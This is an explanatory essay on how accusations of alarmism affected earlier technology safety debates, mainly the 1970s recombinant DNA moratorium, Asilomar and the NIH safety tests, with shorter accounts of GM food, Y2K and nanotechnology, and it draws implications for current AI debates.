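# How the charge of fearmongering reshaped earlier technology safety debates, and what follows for AI

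## What is the charge of fearmongering, and how can its effects be traced?

To accuse someone of fearmongering, or alarmism, is to say that their warning frightens people more than the evidence justifies. People who publicly warn about a new technology often face this accusation. This is understandable, because there is usually little evidence either way when they speak, so listeners judge the person as well as the argument. People who warn about artificial intelligence face the accusation now. It was also made in earlier disputes, which are old enough to have left letters, test results and recollections. Four of these disputes, about a laboratory technique, a kind of food, a software fault and a machine that nobody has built, are especially useful for tracing how the accusation affects research and the people who give warnings.

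### Four controversies

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues made the first such hybrid in 1972, and a year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier method. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the episode in the magazine Distillations, reports that Berg then began to get telephone calls from scientists who wanted materials for "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the hazards at all. Some scientists feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes for cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 Berg and ten co-signatories published a letter asking for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in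 California, to decide how to start again. Some of the sharpest charges of alarmism came from inside the field. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Once city councils and Congress took up the matter, Berg too complained that it was "charged with hysteria".

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering a plant's genes in the laboratory, often adding a gene from another species. In June 1992 the New York Times printed a letter from Paul Lewis about the US Food and Drug Administration's decision not to review such crops case by case. If scientists wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", he wrote, perhaps it was time to light some torches and head to the castle. In LINGUIST List's *Franenfood*, contributors to a mailing list put his letter among the earliest uses of the word they could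 find. By February 1999 British newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein foods". Dixon (1999), in *The paradoxes of genetically modified foods*, named celebrity chefs, Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the Prince of Wales among those making the debate more heated, despite a favourable verdict from a House of Lords committee. That month the press also widely covered Arpad Pusztai's experiments on GM potatoes. James, Burke and Pennington (1999), three scientists with long experience of food safety, objected in *'Frankenstein' foods* to the public fears the coverage had raised. In May the prime minister, Tony Blair, blamed the media for "hysteria", as The Independent reported in *Blair blames GM hysteria on the press*.

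The Y2K problem came from programmers' habit of storing years as two digits, which saved memory when it was expensive but meant software could mistake 2000 for 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager wrote about the problem in March 1993 and got little attention. His next article appeared in Computerworld that September under the headline "Doomsday 2000". He told IT World Canada that he was not responsible for the headline, that it still got him labeled a "doomsayer", and that he had only wanted to get the fault repaired. The article itself did compare the approach of 2000 to a car crash. The Los Angeles Times essay *'Y2K or Not Y2K'* (1999), written by a computer consultant, described people who planned to wait in the hills with six months of food, water, cash and bullets, and called the panic "utter nonsense".

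The last case began with Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. He later called the project molecular manufacturing. Assemblers that copied themselves might escape control and consume living matter, a scenario known as grey goo, and Drexler wrote that such machines posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". An essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in Wired in April 2000 and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in 2002 brought such fears to a much larger audience. Drexler's best-known accuser was Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist and a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme, who argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003)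 introduced the four open letters in which the two men debated.

### What the accusation claims

These critics used similar words for different complaints, and a reply that disposes of one can leave another standing.

Often the complaint is that the danger is unreal or exaggerated, which tests can help assess. The Los Angeles Times consultant thought that, at worst, a mortgage company's computer would calculate that you had not paid for 100 years and send you a late notice. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 per cent could mishandle dates in some way. That is decent evidence against the view that the fault was imaginary, but not against the view of the consultant, who had worked on three repair projects that year and denied only that civilisation would collapse. People need to agree on which danger they mean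 before they argue over whether it is exaggerated.

Another complaint is that the warner has a hidden motive. Paul Harborne, who ran the year-2000 programme at the telephone company BT, told Prospect that the truth lay "somewhere between Doomsday and 'it's all a con.'" The tests of the 4,000 packages don't help a reader who suspects a con, because a consultancy ran them and consultancies had advice to sell. Such a reader needs to know who is paying the warner, or better still, to hear from a witness with nothing to gain. BT comes closer to that than a company selling repairs, because it faced a repair bill of its own. A motive does not make a warning false, but it gives people a reason to look for a second source.

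Another complaint is that the warning itself does harm. Philip Abelson, the editor of Science, worried that the recombinant DNA debate would "disturb the public unnecessarily" and bring harmful restrictions on all research. Someone can fear such restrictions and still grant that the danger is real, so proving the danger does not settle the complaint. The warner has to compare the harm of speaking with the harm of keeping quiet. Drexler tried to do this in his reply to Smalley, who feared that nanotechnology would lose public support if people talked about its dangers. Drexler argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research imperative, and that calming the public with false claims of impossibility risked "a destructive backlash".

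Critics usually combine these complaints. Most of Smalley's last letter is about chemistry. He argued that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm will usually produce the wrong reaction, and that controlling it would take something very like an enzyme. He then turned to some essays by Houston schoolchildren who were afraid of self-copying nanobots, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." The New Atlantis (2004) read this as giving up on scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal, which is a little unfair given how much chemistry comes first. But the chemical argument and the charge of scaring children need separate replies, and Drexler's calculations could answer only the first. The White House AI adviser David Sacks combined all three complaints in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging startups,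 as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

### Three tests of credibility

Saying that a warner "kept their credibility" can mean that decision-makers still listened to them afterwards, that later evidence supported the warning, or that peers and the public still trusted them. One of these can be true without the others more often than one might expect.

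Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of a warner who was wrong and kept access. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) looked back after twenty years and wrote that some scientists in the 1970s had thought the work posed no risk, and that the overwhelming assessment by 1995 was that those scientists had been right. Yet officials had adopted guidelines and relaxed them as knowledge grew, Congress had passed no restrictive law, and in their view scientists had gained from speaking up. Both had been among the warners, and Maxine Singer had helped to organise Asilomar, so they were judging a process they had taken part in. Their admission about the danger deserves more weight than their praise for the process, because it counts against their own warnings.

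In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), the philosopher Huw Price offers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren as an example of the opposite case, people who were right and lost their standing. They were ridiculed before they won a Nobel prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. They were not warning about a technology, and they eventually regained their standing, but patients presumably waited longer for a good treatment. Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, asks how much harm such a delay would do if the ridiculed scientist had spotted a route to a new pandemic. He also describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject becomes so disreputable that anyone who looks at it with an open mind is tainted too, so nobody respectable looks. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can occur near room temperature, which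 most physicists reject. He acknowledges that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Ridicule is therefore no sign of being right. But the trap does suggest that the tests interfere with one another, because once a warner has lost the trust of peers, the research that might have supported the warning may never happen.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for one way scientists withdraw that trust. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he studied how scientists describe science to the public in ways that exclude certain people. He found that they do this to extend their authority into other professions' territory, to expel rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur", and to protect their independence by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used boundary-work against George Combe,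 a champion of phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not give phrenology a section. Some phrenological ideas later entered respectable psychology without him.

A charge of fearmongering can work in the same way. In January 2000 a speaker in the British Parliament called the phrase "Frankenstein foods" "emotive and non-scientific", according to Hansard (2000), the official record. Smalley told Drexler he was living "in a pretend world". Remarks like these shift the argument from whether the technology is dangerous to who counts as a scientist. They may still be correct; phrenology, for example, was wrong. Gieryn did not think that the people who draw these boundaries act in bad faith.

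Later evidence can also mislead, because a warning that leads to successful repairs can look foolish when nothing happens. This is the preparedness paradox, and Y2K is the usual example. Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* later described the date change as mostly a "nonevent", with exceptions such as a video shop whose computer calculated that a tape had been out since 1900 and charged a late fee of $91,250. A quiet January is what one would expect whether the repairs had succeeded or the fault had never mattered much.

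Telling a false alarm, a warning about a danger that was absent or negligible, from an averted disaster requires a comparison, either with places that prepared less or with a time when the precautions lapsed. Recombinant DNA allows the second comparison. After regulators lifted most of the restrictions, researchers did millions of experiments, and Berg and Singer still knew of no documented hazard to public health. That looks much more like a false alarm than an averted disaster. Anyone whose prediction fails can invoke the preparedness paradox, so that explanation needs this kind of evidence.

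### Telling the accusation's effect from other causes

If someone who warns about a technology softens her message a year after critics call her an alarmist, she may be responding to the accusation, new evidence, a commercial interest or a bill before the legislature. These tend to occur together. For example, Boyer signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, while laboratory results were accumulating.

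The best evidence is a document from the time in which the person gives a reason for the change. In February 1978 Berg drafted an update to his letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm, and that the past four years had "strikingly altered our assessment". He appears to credit the evidence, not the critics. Timing provides a check, because evidence cannot have caused a change that came before it. Distillations describes Berg racing around city councils and university boards well before that draft, trying to head off what he called "pre-emptive strikes" against the research. The threat of regulation explains that campaign better than the later studies or Watson's insults do. Berg's lower estimate of the danger was a separate change, and the evidence may well have caused it, as he said.

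Memoirs and interviews need to be read more carefully than letters. In 1977 Berg told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues; in 1995 he and Singer wrote about its benefits. Both statements may be sincere, but only the earlier one is good evidence of how the pressure felt. Scientists also have a reason to say that data changed their minds, because that is what is expected of them. An admission that they dropped a subject out of fear of criticism is therefore stronger evidence.

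The effects of an accusation are easier to trace when other causes stay nearly constant. In 2003 members of Congress and a conservative lobbying group attacked a list of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as a waste of public money. Most of the grants were for studies of sexual behaviour and drug use. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended them all and withdrew none. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51 per cent said that they now kept "red flag" words out of their applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. Another 7 per cent had recast studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 per cent had dropped studies or not renewed them. Four people changed jobs because of the attack. About a tenth were proud to be on the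 list, though even those emboldened by the attack censored themselves.

The existing grants were safe, so lost funding cannot explain this, but expectations about future funding might. More than half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, and some NIH officers advised applicants to change their wording. Kempner had no comparison group of researchers who had not been attacked, and the accusation was one of waste, not fearmongering, so her figures do not carry over to the four controversies. We can still ask her questions about which words disappeared, which studies stopped, and what reasons researchers gave. We also have to ask whether the warning itself stopped research, because a warning can do so without any help from its critics, as the 1974 moratorium did.

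The charge's effect is hardest to see when someone tones down a warning before any critic reads it. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and her co-authors found in 2012 that climate scientists' projections had tended to underestimate the effects of warming. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and, according to the environmental magazine Grist, attributed it to pressure to appear objective. If they are right, fear of the charge can soften warnings even when nobody makes it. In that case, early drafts and private letters are the most likely places to find evidence.

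In other cases, the available record doesn't show why someone changed position. In February 2000 Blair, who had dismissed concerns about GM food as hysteria nine months before, conceded that GM crops were potentially dangerous. Farmers Weekly's *Blair U-turn* (2000) collected explanations from the next morning's newspapers. The Financial Times speculated that he wanted to catch protesters off guard at a conference on GM food in Edinburgh that week, while The Guardian saw an appeal to traditional Labour supporters. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses by outsiders, and neither involves new evidence about the crops. Without a note or memoir from somebody in the room, the reason for his change remains unknown.

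## How did the biologists who halted recombinant DNA work answer the charge of alarmism?

The recombinant DNA debate is much better documented than Blair's change of mind. The organisers of Asilomar taped the sessions, many of the scientists kept their letters, and Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in July 1975, kept diaries and later wrote two accounts of the affair. Some colleagues thought the biologists who called the halt had frightened people for nothing, while others thought they had not worried nearly enough.

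### A warning from inside the field

Berg first worried about his own experiment. In 1971 he was planning to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry genes into animal cells, and his graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to grow SV40 genes in E. coli, a gut bacterium. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. That June Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, rang Berg and advised him to choose a virus that could not grow in "a bug that grows in your gut", according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg was indignant, Distillations reports, but he asked other scientists what they thought and postponed the experiment that autumn.

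Berg's restraint did not bind other laboratories. In June 1973 Boyer told a Gordon Conference, one of a series of summer meetings for specialists, about the easy new method of joining DNA, and somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. Singer and Söll published the request in Science, warning of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". Meanwhile, some of the scientists asking Stanford for materials planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. He recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked" by their plans.

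The academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which met at MIT in April 1974. He remembered Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked researchers to think hard before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

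The biologists could not rule out an accident. E. coli lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a dangerous piece of DNA might spread far from the laboratory. Nobody knew how often that would happen, or whether an animal gene would even work inside a bacterium. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and scientists at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, found no sign that their cancer rates had changed. But those people had been exposed to the virus in its natural form, so the finding was weak evidence about SV40 genes multiplying in gut bacteria. Most of the experiments that could have settled the question were ones the signers wanted to stop.

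Most of the researchers were biochemists or molecular biologists with "very little microbiological training", as Zinder put it in an interview that Peterson (2010) quotes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. They therefore did not know the usual ways of protecting an investigator from infection. The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others.

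### Colleagues who thought it overblown

The complaint about alarmism started before anyone had proposed a halt. In August 1973 Paul Marks, who chaired the academy's medical division, replied to the Singer–Söll request that he was as worried about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards themselves. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, wished the 1974 letter had been worded "less pompously". After Asilomar he called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad", nearly all without experience of dangerous germs, who were discussing hazards "not even known to exist".

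Anderson was irritated partly because Nature had accidentally dropped a word from the letter, which made it look as if the signers wanted to ban his own long-standing research. But he also had a serious objection. He knew far more about infection than most of the signers, and he brought evidence to Asilomar that K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to pass plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange) to other gut bacteria. He still voted for the final statement because he had not had time to think through all the issues.

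Watson's position is harder to explain because he had earlier favored caution. At the January 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. Watson replied that he could not accept them so easily, because the people who died might have had no part in the work. He signed the letter in 1974. On the second day of the 1975 conference, however, he called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions that a panel had just proposed. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months.

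Little evidence had arrived in that time. Watson's reason, given in *Dangers in the lab?*, an interview from 2008–09, was that "when you have no quantitative estimate of the risk, you shouldn't regulate". That principle would have ruled out the 1974 letter too. He also complained that people who worked on bacteria could carry on while those who wanted to study cancer had to wait. By then he was director of Cold Spring Harbor, which had a strong interest in tumour viruses. A more charitable explanation is that he may have expected a pause of a few months and then faced years of rules, since he had suggested the follow-up meeting himself, partly to keep the delay short. He thought he had been a "jackass" to sign. By 1977 he was calling the affair "hopelessly overblown" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

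The organisers answered such critics by admitting that nobody could measure the danger, rather than insisting that it was great, and they asked for precautions that matched their best guess. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, asked the hall whether anyone believed the work could go ahead "with absolutely no hazard". He also pressed for biological containment, which meant crippling the bacteria and viruses so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This was clever because it gave impatient researchers a task that would let them resume their work. One group stayed up late that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning.

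On the last evening a panel of lawyers described what a court might do to a scientist after an accident, and the organisers wrote their statement overnight. They sorted experiments into four levels of danger, with stricter containment at each higher level, and called for continuous review so that the rules could tighten or loosen. Nearly everyone voted for the statement, but four or five people voted against it, including Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen. Cohen, who had also signed the 1974 letter, objected that he had not seen the final wording. The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

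At this stage, the scorn of colleagues changed very little. Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the participants accepted restrictions because they feared that the federal government would impose harsher ones. Lederberg feared the government too, but he drew the opposite conclusion, warning that the panel's recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". Both camps wanted to keep legislators out, and much of their quarrel at Asilomar was about whether writing rules would satisfy legislators or prompt them to act.

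### Critics who wanted a bigger question

Other scientists thought that Berg and his colleagues had asked too little. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The letter's signers included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, in 1969. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, made much the same point in person, telling the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society.

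Two eminent biologists worried more about mistakes that could not be undone. Erwin Chargaff, whose work on the bases in DNA had helped Watson and Francis Crick find the double helix, argued in Science in 1976 that nobody could recall a new form of life once it had escaped. Robert Sinsheimer, who headed biology at Caltech and had been at Asilomar, feared that researchers would breach a natural barrier between the genes of bacteria and those of higher organisms, and that any harm would be irreversible. Later research addressed some of these concerns. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that fears about moving DNA between species had mostly disappeared, because biologists had found that it happens in nature.

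No experiment would have satisfied Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz. "The issue," he said on television in 1977, "is whether we should do this stuff in the first place." He worried that people would use the technique to alter human beings. That worry was familiar enough by May 1973 that *Medical World News* reassured its readers about "human genetic engineering", according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States. Yet the Asilomar organisers kept the subject off their programme.

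Berg and Singer defended that choice as deliberate, saying they made it partly because there was no time and partly because such uses were speculative and not imminent. That seems a fair reply for a meeting of less than four days about laboratory safety. It is a less convincing reason for avoiding the subject of money, as the conference also did. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg knew about it before the conference, as Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified by the patent, and thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. Opponents who suspected hidden motives could then have cited the patent application as evidence.

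### From caution to lobbying

The organisers had written their statement for other specialists. Philip Handler, the academy's president, said they had addressed "only … the cognoscenti in the field". Everyone else learned about the dangers from the sixteen journalists at the conference, and many people were alarmed. By early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger was proposing prison and fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of eleven members, most of them non-scientists, to license laboratories.

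The scientists who had been called alarmists later tried to calm public fears and accused their own opponents of alarmism. At Asilomar the organisers had asked speakers to play down the benefits of the research, and one of them, David Baltimore, had opened the meeting by saying that the hazards mattered more. Two years later Berg told Congress that the proposed controls would "stultify the creativity and initiative" behind the discovery and drive young scientists away. Zinder, who in 1974 had wanted the guts to stop other people's experiments, lobbied furiously against a restrictive bill in New York until Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it, as the journalist Victor McElheny recalled in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. Berg dismissed some of his opponents' arguments on television as "facetious" and complained of hysteria in a letter to a California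 legislator.

This was less of a reversal than it looks. In 1974 the signers had asked for a pause while researchers assessed the hazards and the NIH drew up guidelines, and those guidelines existed by mid-1976. The California bill that infuriated Berg would have permanently imposed rules at least as strict, whereas the Asilomar statement allowed rules to loosen as people learned more, so one could consistently support the statement and oppose the bill. The emphasis did shift, however, from the doubts to the benefits.

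The threat of legislation explains most of that change, as it does Berg's tour of city councils. In his letter to the California legislator, Berg blames politics and "intrigue, distrust, and cynicism". He and Singer later recalled that some scientists had come to see the public debate itself as a great threat because it might bring "debilitating restrictions or even prohibitions". Fredrickson, who had to both protect the public and promote the research, estimated that the controversy took at least half of his working time from 1976 to 1978. These later accounts agree with the letters Berg wrote during the controversy.

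New evidence arrived partway through the campaign and probably kept it going. In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that K-12 could turn into an epidemic germ, and the studies behind Berg's unpublished 1978 update were also reassuring. Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977, according to McElheny, but scientists kept pressing for looser rules. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by early 1979 Singer worried the committee was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported making the guidelines voluntary. A lower estimate of the danger could explain that, as could an ordinary wish to get on with their work, but fear of Congress hardly could.

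The effect of the charge of alarmism is much harder to detect. Distillations suggests that the backlash from colleagues "surely stoked introspection" in Berg, which is likely but a guess. In 1975, when colleagues' scorn was one of the main pressures on him, he did not withdraw the warning. In 1977 he complained mostly about legislators and activists. When the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him that March whether he regretted speaking out, Berg said that it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to do it again. By then he had been through two years of hearings as well as Watson's insults, and either could have caused his doubt.

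The lobbying was only part of the reason the federal bills failed. McElheny attributes the end of Kennedy's proposal partly to animosity between two chairmen in the House of Representatives that was unrelated to the research.

The warning did slow research. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. Walters, who admires the process, thinks the conference and the NIH rules together set the field back by two or three years at most. Watson, the most scornful critic of the process, remembered a similar delay of two years for most work and four for work on cancer viruses. Fredrickson noticed that the restrictions also hindered the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were.

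### The Cambridge review board

The fiercest local fight was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory for genetic research. Mayor Al Vellucci, who enjoyed quarrelling with the university, told the press that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster, and asked, "Is this the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream?" On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held a hearing on whether to ban all recombinant DNA work in the city. Science for the People handed out flyers, television crews came, and the hearing lasted until one in the morning. Singer and scientists from Harvard and MIT explained the technique and its benefits, but mostly left the councillors confused.

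At a calmer meeting two weeks later, the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of Cambridge residents. The board included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. Its members visited laboratories at both universities, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel-winning Harvard biologist who opposed the research. Unlike the councillors in June, they had time to hear claims, inspect laboratories and then hear the claims disputed.

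After about six months the board recommended that the city turn the NIH guidelines into an ordinance, and the council did so, making Cambridge the first American city to legislate on recombinant DNA. The ordinance gave legal force to rules that the NIH had written for federally funded laboratories. The board's lay members heard both sides at length and ended up very close to the scientists' own rules, some distance from both Vellucci's warnings of monsters and Watson's wish for no regulation at all. This is only one case, and a city with two famous universities may not be typical, but it counts against the fear, common among scientists at the time, that the public would panic.

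The dispute did Cambridge some harm in the short run. The Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his recombinant work to Cold Spring Harbor, which had more secure laboratories, and the biotechnology company Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. McElheny presents both moves as signs of a wider fear that a patchwork of American rules would cripple the field, so the city's ordinance may be only partly responsible. But Biogen later set up in Cambridge, and the city, where companies at least knew which rules they had to follow, became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

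### Fifty years of second thoughts

The participants grew prouder of Asilomar with age. "We bungled things," Berg said. "But we built some sort of edifice." Baltimore thinks that things "would have been a lot worse" without it. Berg won a Nobel prize in 1980, so his colleagues evidently did not hold the warning against him for long. Walters goes further and argues that the public gained confidence in the scientists because they raised safety questions before any harm had occurred. He contrasts this with the false reassurances people later received about blood supplies in the early years of AIDS and about beef during the mad cow crisis. His argument is plausible, but he offers no measurement of public confidence, and several years of angry hearings suggest that it fell before it rose.

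Fredrickson proposed judging the conference only by what the people voting in 1975 knew. This meant ignoring both the absence of the feared disasters and the many discoveries that followed. By that standard, a short halt was sensible, even though the danger turned out to be absent or very small.

Historians have been more critical of the choice of participants. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky complained in 1982 that Berg had picked the guests himself and that the organisers had controlled dissent and limited the topics. Like Anderson, he thought they should have asked health bodies to nominate experts on infection, though he admitted that a more open process might have become unmanageable. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), Cobb regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. The conference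 did not discuss these weapons, which a recent treaty appeared to have dealt with. But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret programme to make them, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, says Asilomar's legacy lies more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in any rule the conference produced, and calls its reputation "near-mythic". Yi doubts that self-government worked very well even then, because researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. McElheny, who reported on the conference for the New York Times, says in the DNA Learning Center's *Why Asilomar conference was a bad idea, Victor McElheny* that the conference is a poor model for relations between science and society.

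The anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 was broader. About 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous groups, discussed weapons, ownership and profit as well as safety. They could not agree on a position for each theme, and the organisers instead published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those attending. Cobb, who was there, concedes that the meeting fell short of its ambitions, though he thinks it was a good place to start arguments. For fifty years critics have blamed Berg for asking too narrow a question in 1975, but the narrowness is probably also why he had a proposal to put to a vote.

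## Did the safety tests on recombinant DNA answer the fears?

The rules that came out of Asilomar were based largely on guesses about the danger. Over the next few years the NIH paid for experiments and meetings to replace the guesses with evidence, and then relaxed the rules. The evidence was reassuring, but nearly all of it concerned one laboratory bacterium, and some of the scientists who chose the tests were impatient to get on with their own research.

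### What an accident would have required

The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, set out the steps to a disaster in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). Researchers would have to put a hazardous gene into a bacterium without realising it. The bacterium would then have to escape, multiply, find somewhere to live (most likely a human gut) and make something that caused disease. The chance of the accident is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it, so the accident is impossible if any step is. Four steps with a one-in-a-hundred chance each, for example, would give a chance of one in 100 million.

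One of these steps could be bypassed, though, because a feeble strain that soon died in the gut might first pass its new gene to a hardier bacterium on a plasmid. Peterson notes that Berg and Mertz had chosen K-12 because, unlike most E. coli, it can exchange genetic material. Researchers therefore had to find out what K-12 might pass on before it died, as well as show that it dies quickly in people.

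The NIH began planning contracts in the summer of 1975 to test several of the steps. The Naval Biosciences Laboratory simulated accidental spills. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured how well the weakened strains survived in mice, a Tufts University group tested them in mice and human volunteers, and a University of Texas group studied sewage treatment plants. Spending on the contracts was highest in 1978, at a little over half a million dollars. No experiment could settle the vaguest fears, such as "massive ecological disruptions", because nobody knew what to measure.

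Until results came in, the guidelines relied on two kinds of protection. Physical containment was meant to keep the bacteria in the laboratory. P1, the lowest of four levels, required little more than ordinary good practice, while P4, the highest, required airlocks, sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out. Biological containment, which Brenner had pressed for at Asilomar, used weakened strains. K-12 was already fairly weak after decades in the laboratory. For riskier experiments, the guidelines required a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA outside the laboratory.

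Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built χ1776, the best-known crippled strain. To build its cell wall, the strain needed a chemical that the gut does not supply, and bile killed it. Curtiss (1977) came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and asked the NIH to ease its rules for them.

Daniel Nathans, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins who had signed the 1974 letter, testified that these precautions went far beyond those usually taken with typhoid or diphtheria germs. He thought an epidemic very unlikely, because a germ needs a whole set of specialised genes to cause one. But he warned that the planned experiments were "not likely to resolve many uncertainties".

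### Three meetings

In 1976 a committee of virologists met at the NIH to plan a test of the fear that had stopped Berg's experiment. They would put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria and see whether the bacteria gave animals tumours. They had to decide whether to use a strain that thrives in animals, which would make the test as hard as possible to pass, or a weakened laboratory strain, which would make it easier.

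The historian Susan Wright later found a transcript of the meeting in an archive at MIT. Grist quotes one participant who thought that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and said a lot of science was at stake. The participants wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment" and settled on the weakened bacteria.

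Grist concludes that the scientists "fudged the test", which is too harsh. Most laboratories used K-12, so testing it gave the NIH information about the experiments it was regulating. But avoiding bad publicity is a poor reason to choose a safety test, even when good reasons support the same choice. The transcript is also unusually direct evidence of what shaped the research. The scientists worried that a frightening result would bring regulation and delay their work, but they do not seem to have worried about being called alarmists.

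The next meeting, at Falmouth in June 1977, brought together 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology, the kind of experts critics said Asilomar had lacked. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they concluded that K-12 does not flourish in the human gut, and that it had not become harmful even when researchers gave it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease. This is strong evidence, because deliberately adding such genes is a much harsher test than accidentally adding a random piece of DNA. They also concluded that nobody had shown the permitted type of plasmid spreading from K-12 to other E. coli in the gut. This is less reassuring, because researchers might not have looked hard enough to detect it.

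Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts, who chaired the meeting, wrote to Fredrickson that July and reported unanimous agreement that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Opponents of the congressional bills had the letter within weeks, but the Journal of Infectious Diseases did not publish the proceedings, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, until the following May. Some Falmouth participants, including Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School, objected that there had been no such agreement about genes passing from K-12 to the hardier strains that live in people.

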